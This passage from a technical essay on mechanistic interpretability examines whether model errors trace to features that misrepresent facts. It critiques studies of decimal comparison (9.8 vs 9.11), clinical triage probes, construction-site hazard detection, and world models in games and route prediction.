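In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) asked whether attribution graphs differ between correct and incorrect steps of written reasoning. They replaced the neuron layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and drew a graph for each step. From each graph they calculated summary statistics, such as how many features were active, how strongly they fired and how densely they were connected. A classifier then used these statistics to predict whether the step was wrong.

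| Task | Share of steps that were wrong | AUROC of the graph classifier | AUROC of the best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic expressions | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| School word problems | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, but wrong steps are so rare that most of the steps the classifier flags would be correct. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it has to flag 37% of the correct ones. Among 10,000 steps with 120 errors, it would flag 114 wrong steps and about 3,660 correct ones, so only 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong.

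Zhao and colleagues drew their graphs at the end of each step, when the wrong result was already in the text. When they used the last token before the step instead, the AUROC for arithmetic fell from 92.5% to 86.0%. Some of the signal therefore appears only after the mistake and can't have caused it.

A feature can also predict errors when it fires correctly. The model solved 94.8% of arithmetic problems with three operators and 52.8% of those with ten, so a feature that correctly registered a long expression would predict wrong answers. The classifier also beat the other methods among problems with the same number of operators, so length doesn't fully explain its results. But it uses only summary numbers and, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't determine whether any feature fired appropriately. The patterns it learned are also specific to the task. When the classifier was trained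 on arithmetic, its AUROC on word problems was only 57.0%.

*HalluSAE* (2026) attributes invented answers to individual SAE features with functions such as "entity confusion". A feature that closely matches a type of mistake is a useful warning sign, but the match doesn't show that the feature stood for something false.

### Two repairs with multiplication features

Zhao and colleagues used the classifier to find features to change. In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 and finished with 105. It should have added 7 to 14 first, which gives 7 × 21 = 147. The classifier flagged the multiplication step, and the researchers traced the warning to a highly active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 and reached 147.

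Their other example was −(5 + (4 × 9)). The model correctly reached 41, then subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. This time the researchers amplified a multiplication feature just before the mistake. The model multiplied −1 by 41 and got the correct answer, −41.

Both changes affected the answer, at least in the version of the model with transcoders, but the features may not have been wrong. The expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) contains a multiplication, so a feature for multiplication should fire on it. The activation was false only if the feature stood for "multiply next". A feature in the last layer may promote the word "Multiply", but it would then reflect an order of operations already set in earlier layers. Blocking that word leaves addition as the obvious alternative, even if the mistake began elsewhere.

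The low activation in the other example isn't clearly an error either. Negating 41 doesn't require multiplication, since 0 − 41 also gives −41. The mistake was to start from −1 instead of 0, and amplifying the multiplication feature gave the model another way to reach the answer.

Zhao and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and report one expression for each repair. To show that suppressing the feature corrects errors in the order of operations, they would need to test it on many such errors and compare the results with those from suppressing random features. They would also need to test expressions such as (7 × 14) + 7, where multiplying first is correct and suppressing the feature could cause a mistake.

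### Missed hazards in clinical triage

The clinical study mentioned earlier, *Interpretability without actionability*, also tried to correct the model's missed hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B had flagged 65 of the 144 hazards among 400 patient cases, although a linear probe on its internal state had an AUROC of 98.2%. AUROC isn't comparable with the model's sensitivity of 45.1%, so accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96.3% of the cases correctly, 26 points more than the model's answers at 70.3%.

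The researchers probably counted some correct answers as misses. They had searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor", and this search overlooked advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". An improved search raised the model's measured sensitivity to 72.9% and reduced the number of missed hazards from 79 to 39, so about half of the errors that the researchers tried to correct may have been scoring errors.

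The probe may also have learned where the cases came from. One physician wrote 200 of them for the study, and the other 200 were real patient messages.

| Source | Hazards | Benign cases |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |
| Total | 144 | 256 |

A classifier that used only the source, and labeled every physician-written case a hazard, would have an AUROC of 82.6% and an accuracy of 80%, which is higher than the model's accuracy. The paper doesn't test the probe within each source, although its figures limit how much the source can explain.

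Pairing each of the 144 hazards with each of the 256 benign cases gives 36,864 pairs, and an AUROC of 98.2% means that the probe ranked fewer than 700 of them wrongly. The physician wrote both cases in 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs. Even if every wrongly ranked pair were among these, the probe's AUROC on physician-written cases would still be about 92%, so the probe must have learned more than how to tell physician-written cases from real messages. On real messages, the same calculation guarantees an AUROC of only about 69%, because there are just 2,256 pairs. Both calculations treat the five parts of the cross-validation as one set.

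A probe on the earliest layer already had an AUROC of 96.4%, so the words in a case may be almost enough to identify a hazard. The model's state contains that information, but this is weak evidence that the model had inferred that the patient was in danger.

The researchers then trained an SAE on the middle layer and found 3,695 features that were significantly more or less active on hazards. They held the top 20 at their average activation on hazards that the model had flagged. This corrected none of the 79 misses and disrupted none of the 65 correct warnings. The paper suggests that later layers compensated for the change, but the experiment doesn't test this, and there are other plausible explanations:

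- The comparison of hazards with benign cases didn't separate the two sources. Some of the 20 features may have represented the style of physician-written cases.
- The SAE may have been poor. The researchers trained it on only 62,662 tokens, all from these 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features fired per token.
- The change may have been too small to affect any answer. Holding random features at set values had no effect either, whereas adding a random direction at a later layer changed 14 answers.

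A useful check would have been to increase the change until it altered at least some answers. Without that check, the zero corrections don't show whether the model's answers depend on these features.

Another method, which pushed the state towards its average on correctly flagged hazards, corrected 19 of the 79 misses and disrupted 4 of the 65 correct warnings at its highest strength. These counts leave out the 216 benign cases that the model had cleared, where the push might have caused false alarms, so the result doesn't establish that the method corrects misses without breaking other answers. Random controls are just as important, because in a different model, suppressing hazard-related concepts corrected 17 of 85 misses, while suppressing random concepts corrected 26.

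None of these experiments identifies a feature that stood for something false. If the probe is right, the model's state contained accurate information that the model didn't use well in its answers.

### False alarms with the distance represented correctly

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) makes a stronger case that a model can represent the relevant fact correctly and still answer wrongly. Zhou asked two models that process images and text whether a worker was dangerously close to an excavator, and they had to answer HAZARD or SAFE. To make the images, Zhou digitally removed the workers from 355 photographs of construction sites and created two versions of each, with the same worker pasted near the excavator in one and far from it in the other.

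The table gives the average score for HAZARD relative to SAFE, where a positive number favours HAZARD, and the share of scenes in which the model wrote HAZARD.

| Scene | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No worker | −0.79 (11%) | 4.77 (100%) |
| Worker far away | 0.69 (76%) | 8.03 (100%) |
| Worker near | 1.31 (85%) | 9.06 (100%) |

Moving the worker closer raised the score in both models, so their answers depended partly on distance. But in Qwen, adding a worker anywhere raised the score by 1.48, and moving the worker from far to near raised it by only another 0.62. The score was usually positive even when the worker was far away. InternVL answered HAZARD even for scenes without a worker.

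Linear probes separated near scenes from far ones with an AUROC of 82% in Qwen and 91% in InternVL, compared with 68% and 63% for the models' own answer scores. Zhou kept both versions of a scene in the same cross-validation fold, so a probe couldn't score well by recognising a background from its training data.

Zhou also checked what the probes indicated when Qwen gave a false alarm, which by its scores happened in 263 of the 355 far scenes. In 154 of them, the probes correctly indicated a worker, an excavator and a large distance. In 47, the distance probe was wrong. The other 62 fell into different categories. The distance probe was right in 77% of the 201 cases that Zhou classified by its output, about the same as its balanced accuracy of 75% over all scenes. If misjudged distance had caused most of the false alarms, the probe should have been wrong unusually often on them. The 47 cases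 don't prove that Qwen misrepresented the distance, since the probe itself makes mistakes.

An investigator who looked only at SAE features could easily have blamed the wrong feature. The best single feature for distance had an AUROC of 54.8%, barely above chance, so there was no clear distance feature to examine. The worker and the excavator had much better features, with AUROCs of 86% and 83%. Since removing the worker from the picture cut Qwen's alarms from 76% to 11%, ablating a "worker" feature might also remove many false alarms. That would look like a successful repair, even though the feature had correctly detected a worker.

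A late internal state is so close to the output that it may represent little more than the answer HAZARD. One could still say that it misrepresented the scene as dangerous, but that would add little to saying that the answer was wrong.

Zhou compared possible repairs with simply raising the score threshold for the model to answer HAZARD, and other studies could do the same. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the model miss more real hazards, so a repair is informative only if it does better than this. With one group of attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between positions) switched off, the model cleared 14.9 percentage points more of the far scenes but missed 10.1 points more of the near ones, which was no better than raising the threshold. None of the individual neurons that Zhou tested met the criteria for a repair.

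Zhou got better results on Qwen by changing the state only when the distance probe indicated that the worker was far away. The model then cleared 58% of far scenes while still flagging 78% of near ones. Raising the threshold to flag the same share of near scenes cleared only 36% of far ones. The correction worked by giving more weight to information already in the state. It had no effect on InternVL, whose bias toward HAZARD was too strong.

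The labels are open to some dispute. Zhou defined "far" by distance in the image, and a few of the workers labeled far were less than one excavator-size from the machine, close enough that a cautious answer may be reasonable. But Qwen still flagged 66% of the scenes in the most distant quarter, where workers were at least 3.5 excavator-sizes away.

It is harder to know whether the explanation holds outside edited pictures. On ordinary photographs labelled by people, Qwen still raised false alarms, clearing only 8 of 70 safe scenes, but the distance probe had an AUROC of just 52%. The probe may have failed because Zhou trained it on pasted workers, or because Qwen's state doesn't represent distance as well in more complicated scenes. A probe trained and tested on ordinary photographs could help distinguish these two possibilities.

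## Worked example: Bible-verse neurons and the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11

In October 2024, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, examined the neurons that were active in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, as it answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Some of these neurons had labels about Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. Their write-up, *Monitor* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), offers a possible reason for the mistake. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so a model that read the numbers as verses might choose 9.11. The study is a good test case because other researchers have studied the same mistake in the same model and explained it differently.

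### How Monitor found the neurons

Monitor is a tool that shows which neurons are unusually active during a conversation or have a high attribution for part of the answer. It relies on labels for all 458,752 neurons in the layers it covers. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) produced these labels with the method described in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. For each neuron, a language model read 10 to 20 of the passages that most activated the neuron and proposed 25 labels. The researchers kept the label with the best simulation score on 20 strongly activating passages and five random ones.

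Monitor then sorts the neurons into clusters. According to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), which uses the tool to study moral reasoning, a language model shortens the labels, a clustering program groups those with similar meanings, and the language model names each group. The clusters therefore depend only on the labels. If the labelling method repeatedly made the same mistake, it would also produce a large "Bible verses" cluster, so the cluster's size doesn't show that the labels are correct.

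### The test

In Transluce's test, the model got 55% of 1,280 comparisons right. Its accuracy rose to 76% after the researchers silenced 500 neurons with labels related to Bible verses, and was 54–57% when they silenced random neurons instead. When they silenced a combined set that included neurons for other concepts, accuracy was 79% according to the write-up's table and 77% according to its text. This discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

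With this many comparisons, chance would rarely move a score by more than 3 points, so it is very unlikely to explain the 21-point rise, a net gain of about 270 correct answers. The model could have corrected 270 wrong answers without getting any new ones wrong, or corrected 400 and got 130 new ones wrong. The second would be a much less convincing repair.

The 55% is also ambiguous, because it could come from guessing or from a consistent wrong rule. For each whole number before the point, there are 729 pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, where one number has one digit after the point, the other has two, and none of those digits is zero. A model that always chose the later verse would be right on 405 of them, or 55.6%. To tell a wrong rule from guessing, one would have to see which pairs the model got wrong.

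### Was the activation wrong?

Neurons are parts of the model itself, so a sparse autoencoder can't be the source of an apparent error. Choosing the reference standard is a bigger problem. If we judge a Bible-verse neuron by its label, it shouldn't fire on an arithmetic question. But if the neuron represents "this could be a chapter and verse", the activation is correct, since some citation styles separate chapter and verse with a period. Likewise, "9.11" may activate associations with the September 11 attacks without the model treating the number as a date.

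9.11 also comes after 9.8 outside the Bible, as in contract sections, software versions and dates (11 September comes after 8 September). Reading the numbers in any of these ways would lead to the same wrong answer, so the answer alone is not evidence that the model is treating them as Bible verses. A neuron that responds to numbered series in general could be labeled "Bible verses" if most of its strongest examples came from Bibles. In that case, the label would be too narrow and the activation could be correct, but using it to compare decimals would be an error.

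### What the labels leave open

On a sample of 100 neurons, simulation scores averaged 0.61 for the automatic labels and 0.55 for labels by a human expert. Choi and colleagues had trained the scoring model on automatic labels, which may have favoured those labels. With a scoring model not trained this way, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. Both sets of scores mostly reflect each neuron's strongest passages. Choi and colleagues warn that neurons with high attributions can be active at levels outside the range in those passages, where the labels may not apply. They also report "bible" neurons that fire on text unrelated to the Bible, and suggest superposition as a possible cause.

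These neurons can also have negative activations, and each direction has its own label. For example, one neuron is strongly positive on text about the East Coast of the United States and strongly negative on text about the Pacific Northwest. A neuron correctly labeled "Bible verses" when positive might be negative on a question about decimals, and silencing it would then remove something other than a Bible-verse signal.

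The test did not include an audit of the 500 neurons. An auditor could pick 50 of them at random and record the strength and sign of each one's activation on the decimal questions. People would then read other passages that activate the neuron about as strongly and with the same sign. If many of these passages were contracts or lists of software versions, the neuron's label would need to change before anyone could call the activation an error.

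### Why silencing them might help anyway

Transluce's researchers gave three other explanations for the improvement. Silencing the neurons may have reduced distraction, the neurons may have had several roles, and the researchers had chosen the concepts using prompts that were also in the test.

If distraction is the cause, the neurons don't need to represent anything false. A user of the forum LessWrong describes a similar repair in a comment on the lab's announcement there, *Introducing Transluce*. Llama answered that "berry" contains no r's, and Monitor showed clusters of neurons about currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two. This is one anecdote without controls, but distraction explains the repair better than a false belief does, because nothing about rupees implies that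 "berry" has no r's.

The random control doesn't rule out distraction, because randomly chosen neurons may be much less active on these questions than the Bible-verse neurons were. A fairer control would silence 500 neurons with unrelated labels, selected in the same way as the Bible-verse neurons and matched to them in activation and attribution.

### A different repair in layer 10

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, corrected the same answer in the same model and attributed the error to the prompt's format. When he put the question between "Q:" and "A:", the model chose 9.11. When he added only "Answer:" after the question, it chose 9.8. He then patched the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the correct run into the incorrect one, and the model answered correctly. Patching layer 9 or 11 in the same way didn't work. Patching layer 10 in the opposite direction made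 the model answer incorrectly in the format that had worked.

This is good evidence that something in the output of these heads determines the answer in those two prompts, but it doesn't show what. Both prompts contain the same numbers, so the patch may carry a better interpretation of the numbers as well as information about the format. The result also doesn't rule out a role for the Bible-verse neurons, since the format might affect how strongly they fire.

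The 1,000 runs behind each main result also provide less evidence than 1,000 independent trials would. Sandoval ran the model at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token, so repeating a prompt 1,000 times is close to running a single trial. His confidence interval of 99.7–100% therefore applies to repeats of one comparison, not to decimal comparisons in general.

Other number pairs are a better test, and he tried five. The "Q:" and "A:" format produced the error in two of them, 9.8 with 9.11 and 10.9 with 10.11, and the patch corrected only the first. The paper still reports this as success on 80% of pairs. The model compared 8.7 with 8.12 correctly in both formats, even though verse 8:12 follows verse 8:7, so neither the format nor the verse order is enough to produce the error.

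Sandoval also concludes that any eight even-numbered heads in layer 10 are enough for the repair, but that seven never are and odd-numbered heads never help. I would wait for a replication before relying on this.

- He describes testing every combination of up to 16 even heads and of up to 16 odd heads, 50 times each. That is over 6.5 million runs, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 4–5 hours of computing.
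- A single even-numbered head has a success rate of 0% in a table and 100% in a figure.
- An appendix lists the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that always works, the opposite of the main text.

Sandoval also names SAE features, such as a "Q&A detector" that is about 1.5 times as active in the failing format. But he assigns the same feature numbers and ratios to layer 10 in one place and to layer 13 in another, although each layer has its own SAE. He acknowledges that he hasn't tested the features' individual roles by ablation.

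### Numbers stored digit by digit

Sandoval links the error to a finding by Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They trained probes on the internal states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for whole numbers up to 2,000. Each probe looked for one digit t as a point on a circle:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

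On this circle, 9 is next to 0. The probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama, while a similar probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time.

To test whether the model uses these digits, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. They then had Llama add zero to the number. Llama gave exactly the intended result in only 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable edit to the number's overall value gave the exact result less than 1% of the time. The digits therefore matter, but the model may also store numbers in other ways.

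Storing digits separately doesn't explain why a model would choose 9.11 as the larger number, because comparing the digits in order after the decimal point gives the correct answer (8 is greater than 1). The model would also have to line those digits up from the right, as in whole numbers, instead of from the left, and so compare 8 with 11. Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers, so this remains a hypothesis.

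Ni (2026) makes a similar proposal about tokens in the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models*. "9.11" often becomes the tokens "9", "." and "11", and the model may compare the last token with the last token of "9.8". Ni doesn't test this with an intervention. The proposal also can't be the whole explanation, because Sandoval's model answered the same question correctly in another format with the same numbers.

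### Two later studies of number comparison

The model may also represent the correct order internally but fail to use it. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. It answered 55% correctly, while a linear probe on its internal state at the end of the question was right 95% of the time. The two figures come from slightly different prompts, and the probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Yuchi and colleagues found that models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, which suggests that they tested few pairs like 9.8 and 9.11.

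Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied how language models answer questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Qwen and Olmo models behaved as if they added up partial cues, such as which number is larger and which unit is larger. When one Qwen model compared nearly equal lengths, the true difference explained 2% of the variation in how strongly it preferred each answer, while the directions of those two cues explained 76%.

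If Llama compares decimals in a similar way, "8 is greater than 1" would compete with "11 is greater than 8". When the two are almost balanced, a small intervention almost anywhere in the model could change the answer. That would explain why silencing neurons and patching attention heads can both correct it, and either repair would then be weak evidence about where the mistake began.

### The verdict

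The evidence supports the causal claim that silencing 500 neurons chosen by their labels makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct better at comparing decimals, while silencing random neurons doesn't. It doesn't show that the model mistook the numbers for Bible verses. Blaming a feature for a wrong answer requires four links, and the weak one is again the claim that the neurons stood for something false. A label that is too narrow explains the results at least as well, and so does distraction. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the model misrepresented the numbers.

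### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would use hundreds of different pairs instead of repeating one. For each whole number before the decimal point, there are 324 pairs like 9.8 and 9.11 in which verse order gives the wrong answer. The investigator should ask about each pair in both orders, because two of the models that Yuchi and colleagues tested almost always chose the second number.

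Some pairs should be impossible as verses. No book of the Bible has more than 150 chapters, so 412.8 and 412.11 can't be verses, and they can't be dates either. Llama has a single token for every whole number up to 999, so 412 is one token, as 9 is. Other pairs should add a zero, as in 9.80 and 9.11. The values don't change, but 9.80 is then larger even if the model treats the part after the point as a whole number.

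The investigator should also ask the model which of two verses comes later, since neurons that represent verse order should help with that question. It would also be useful to add a condition that states what kind of number is meant, though this can't guarantee how the model reads the digits. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) found in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* that models judge the similarity of numbers partly by their spelling, and that specifying a numerical type reduced this tendency but didn't remove it.

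The investigator could choose the neurons as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They ranked neurons in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B by attribution on one set of sentences and tested them on another. About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for singular or plural verbs when the other neurons in the same layers were held at their averages. If a similar search on decimal comparisons found few verse neurons, that would already count against the Bible explanation. The investigator would then audit the verse neurons and set them to their average activation on ordinary decimals.

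| Explanation | Errors on 412.8 and 412.11 | Errors on 9.80 and 9.11 | Effect of silencing verse neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the numbers as verses | Rare | Rare | Corrects 9.8 and 9.11, and harms answers about verse order |
| The neurons represent numbered series in general | Common | Rare | Corrects both kinds of pair, and also harms answers about sections and versions |
| The model treats the part after the point as a whole number, without these neurons | Common | Rare | Little change |
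| Irrelevant neurons distract the model | Common if they fire | Common if they fire | Helps, but so does silencing equally active neurons with unrelated labels |

Each prediction assumes that its explanation is the only cause. If several causes contribute, the investigator can measure how well each one predicts the model's preference between the two answers, as Sasaki and colleagues did.

Sandoval's explanation needs a separate test, using a patch from a question about different numbers. The investigator could run "Which is bigger: 9.2 or 9.31?", where the second number is correct, in the format that works, and patch the output of layer 10's heads into the failing run on 9.8 and 9.11. The model should now choose 9.8 if the patch carries only information about the format, but should still choose the second number, 9.11, if the patch carries the result of the comparison.

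## Trying the procedure where the right answer is known

Nobody has a list of what the neurons in Llama, or any other large language model, should represent, so nobody could check the conclusion of even a good experiment on decimals. To learn how often the procedure misses real errors or reports false ones, an investigator has to try it on a system whose correct internal states are known.

Researchers can test the procedure on systems where the right answer is known, but they know more about some of these systems than others. With synthetic data, they know every feature, but there is no network. A compiled network follows a program that someone wrote. Models trained on games, routes or generated mathematics problems develop their own internal states, but fixed rules determine what those states should contain.

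### Planted features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial states from 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features present in each state. Some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and many can occur only with a more general one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They train SAEs with 4,096 features on these states and match each SAE feature to the planted feature with the most similar direction. They can then calculate each SAE feature's precision and sensitivity exactly, without labels or annotators.

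The best SAE design reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the same states reached 0.974. If the SAE's precision and sensitivity were both 0.88, 120 of every 1,000 firings would occur where the planted feature was absent. None of these firings would be a model error, because no model is involved. The procedure should therefore report no model errors on such data, which makes the data an easy way to test for false reports caused by the SAE.

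The benchmark also shows what causes such mismatches. Letting more features fire raised sensitivity but lowered precision. When the planted features varied more in strength, F1 fell for every design, because weak firings became hard to distinguish from interference. The design that reconstructed the states most accurately still matched the planted features poorly, as did most of the SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' smaller test.

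Planted features have no meaning in words, so this kind of data can't test automatically written labels, as Chanin notes. It also can't test interventions on a model's output.

### Networks built to follow a program

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Compiled weights don't look like trained ones, so the networks in a collection called InterpBench are retrained to have more natural weights while keeping the program's structure. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on this work with 84 circuits and a description of what each of their 163 components does.

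Suppose a network like this follows the circuit described earlier, which compares a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. A colleague can plant a fault by altering the weights so that the state for "the faces match" is wrong for one pair of faces. An investigator who doesn't know what changed should be able to name both the variable and the pair. The program defines which states are correct, so the investigator doesn't have to settle whether any mapping between networks and algorithms is privileged in general.

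Someone first has to check that the network follows its program. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to produce 30 more networks by InterpBench's method, in which 21 failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. In a network like that, a mismatch with the program might come from something the network never learned rather than from the planted fault.

In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) offer good rules for planting faults. They put two or three bugs into each of 42 trained networks and asked AI agents to restore the networks' performance, without telling the agents that anyone had changed the networks. The bugs had to be hard to spot in the weights and exactly reversible. Workarounds such as refitting a layer had to recover less than half of the lost performance, and undoing only one bug had to recover less than 20%.

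The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80% of the lost performance on average. Most agents located bugs, but they often undid a correct edit because the score had not yet improved. An investigator who corrects one of two false features could make the same mistake, so a trial should have separate scores for finding a fault and repairing it. All 42 networks had bugs, so Faro and colleagues' scores don't measure how often an agent would report a fault in a healthy network. The bugs were also in weights, not features.

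### Othello and chess

In a board game, the moves so far determine the position, so researchers can compare the board decoded from a model's state with the real one. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which learned to predict moves from lists of earlier moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on synthetic games and 5.17% of the time for the one trained on championship games.

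*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) recounts that the model's creators also edited its state to represent a different board, and its predictions changed accordingly. This is evidence that the model uses the board. But replacing one board with another is different from correcting a board that the model had got wrong, and there are few mistakes to correct in a model that makes one illegal prediction in 10,000.

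Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, detected illegal moves by measuring how far Othello-GPT's state shifts between moves. The AUROC was about 0.68 with the model's own states and 0.75 with the best of eight SAE designs. But the researchers inserted the illegal moves into the games. The state may shift because the model correctly registers an illegal move, so this doesn't test for internal errors.

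Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for a link between errors in the decoded board and illegal moves in 24 chess models. One of their automated opponents always chose the legal move that made the decoded board least accurate. If board errors caused illegal moves, this opponent should have provoked many of them. In all 12 models trained on random games, it provoked illegal moves less often than an opponent that moved at random.

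They also counted how many of the illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board, as one would expect if the model had misread the position. The share was 2–19% in models trained on the three largest data sets, 11–33% in those trained on the next largest and 26–58% in those trained on the two smallest. (The paper's text describes these numbers the other way round, but only the table's caption fits the paper's conclusion.) So in the better models, most illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board.

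Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has little causal role in most of the models. Their evidence is weaker for earlier layers, because they read the board from the last layer, where the model has almost finished choosing its move. A model could use the board in its middle layers and still carry an unused copy to the end. Editing the board in the middle layers of these chess models, just before an illegal move, would test this more directly.

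### A route model with a known map

The clearest evidence that correcting a model's false representation of its position also corrects its move comes from *World Modeling in Transformers*. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a model trained on random routes through Manhattan to predict a taxi's next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. Other researchers had concluded that the model's internal map was badly wrong because it predicted illegal turns, meaning turns that no street allows.

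Beckmann and colleagues found a direction for each of 4,516 intersections by averaging the model's states there and subtracting the overall average. For 99.6% of the intersections they could test, these directions identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. The model's map was mostly right, but its representations of the intersections shared a small region of the state space and interfered with one another. On trips much longer than those in training, the signal for the true position sometimes weakened, and 8.5% of rides included an illegal turn.

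The table describes the model's state just before 1,681 illegal turns. The last column shows how much of the probability of an illegal turn disappeared when the researchers kept only the part of the position signal for the true intersection.

| State before the illegal turn | Share of cases | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection is most active and overlaps with the true one | 25% | 80% |
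| A wrong intersection is most active and barely overlaps with the true one | 29% | 63% |
| The true intersection is most active, but others interfere | 24% | 90% |
| A feature that promotes stopping is active, and the position is noisy | 16% | 74% |

Most of the remaining cases were unlucky random draws of a turn that the model considered very improbable.

Beckmann and colleagues also induced the error by adding the direction of a wrong intersection to 400 healthy states. The model's preferred turn became illegal in up to 48% of them, and every one of those illegal turns would have been legal at the wrong intersection. Random directions made the preferred turn illegal in 12% of states. This is strong evidence about what the added direction represents, since a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce only turns that are legal at that intersection.

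So this case has good evidence for all four links between a feature and a wrong answer. It also shows how an investigator could go wrong. Most false positions didn't lead to an illegal turn, because intersections with similar directions tend to allow the same turns. In about a quarter of the illegal turns, the most active intersection was the true one, so checking only the strongest feature would have missed the error.

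The repairs used the true position, which someone investigating a language model may not have. Strengthening a correct signal can also help even when its weakness didn't cause the error. Removing only the strongest wrong intersection is a more specific test, and it eliminated 55% of the illegal probability in the table's first group and 34% in the second.

### Quantities that were not ready to compute

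Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, applied the same approach to text closer to ordinary language. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on generated school mathematics problems. Each problem explains, in scrambled order, how quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom depend on one another, and asks for one of them. The model writes a solution that computes one quantity per sentence. In one collection, training problems needed at most 15 operations and the hardest test problems needed 23; in a second collection, these numbers were 21 and 32.

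Suppose A is 5, B is A + 2, D is 3 × A, and C is B + D. Once the solution has computed A and B, D can be computed but C can't, because C depends on D. If the next sentence computes C, that step is wrong.

The researchers tested whether a model treats a quantity as ready by cutting the solution off at the end of a sentence, adding the quantity's name between two markers, and training a linear probe on the resulting state. Training the probe could also slightly adjust the model's input layer, so they ran the same probe on untrained models as a control, and it did much worse. They then measured the probe's accuracy on the quantities the model got wrong.

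| What the probe detects | Accuracy on all quantities | Accuracy on the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity is ready to compute | About 99% | 57–77% |
| The quantity is ready and also needed | 98–99.5% | 40–61% |
| The quantity is needed for the answer | 90–98.5% | 17–49% |

In the first two rows, each mistake is the first wrong quantity in a wrong solution. In the last row, the mistakes are unnecessary quantities in otherwise correct solutions to problems with an unfamiliar kind of question.

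The probe therefore indicated "ready" for 23–43% of the quantities that the model computed too early. Ye and colleagues write that the model's errors stem mainly from such false states. That claim is too strong for readiness alone, since the probe was right about most of these quantities. It fits the unnecessary steps better, because the probe indicated "needed" for 51–83% of them and could do so before the model had written the first word of its solution.

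This is still among the clearest cases of an internal error. The problem itself determines whether a quantity is ready, so the verdict doesn't depend on a label or an annotator. The model needs this information to choose its next sentence, and its state nearly always contains it. The state was wrong before the model wrote the wrong step, so the written mistake can't have caused the error in the state. The Bible-verse neurons don't clearly meet any of these conditions.

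The causal link is the weak part, because Ye and colleagues didn't change the states to see whether the solutions improved. Some quantities may be confusing, so that the probe and the model fail on them independently. The added name is another complication, because the probe reads the model's state after the name has been processed, which isn't quite the state that produced the wrong step. A good follow-up would push the state towards "not ready" just before the mistake and check whether the model computes the missing quantity first.

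### Feature sets built from known attributes

An ordinary language model has no rulebook, but researchers can build a reference set of features for a narrow task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda did this for GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to". The attributes are the recipient's name, the giver's name and the order of the two. Each value of an attribute gets its own vector, and the state is approximately

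$$h \approx \bar{h} + \sum_i \lambda_i \, u_{i,v_i}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average state over the task's sentences, $u_{i,v_i}$ is the vector for attribute i having the value $v_i$ (such as "the recipient is Mary"), and $\lambda_i$ is its weight. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) introduced the weights in *SAGE* because features need not be either on or off. They also automated the search for places where the model uses each attribute, by comparing prompts that differ in only one attribute. This automation let them extend the method to new tasks and to Gemma-2-2B.

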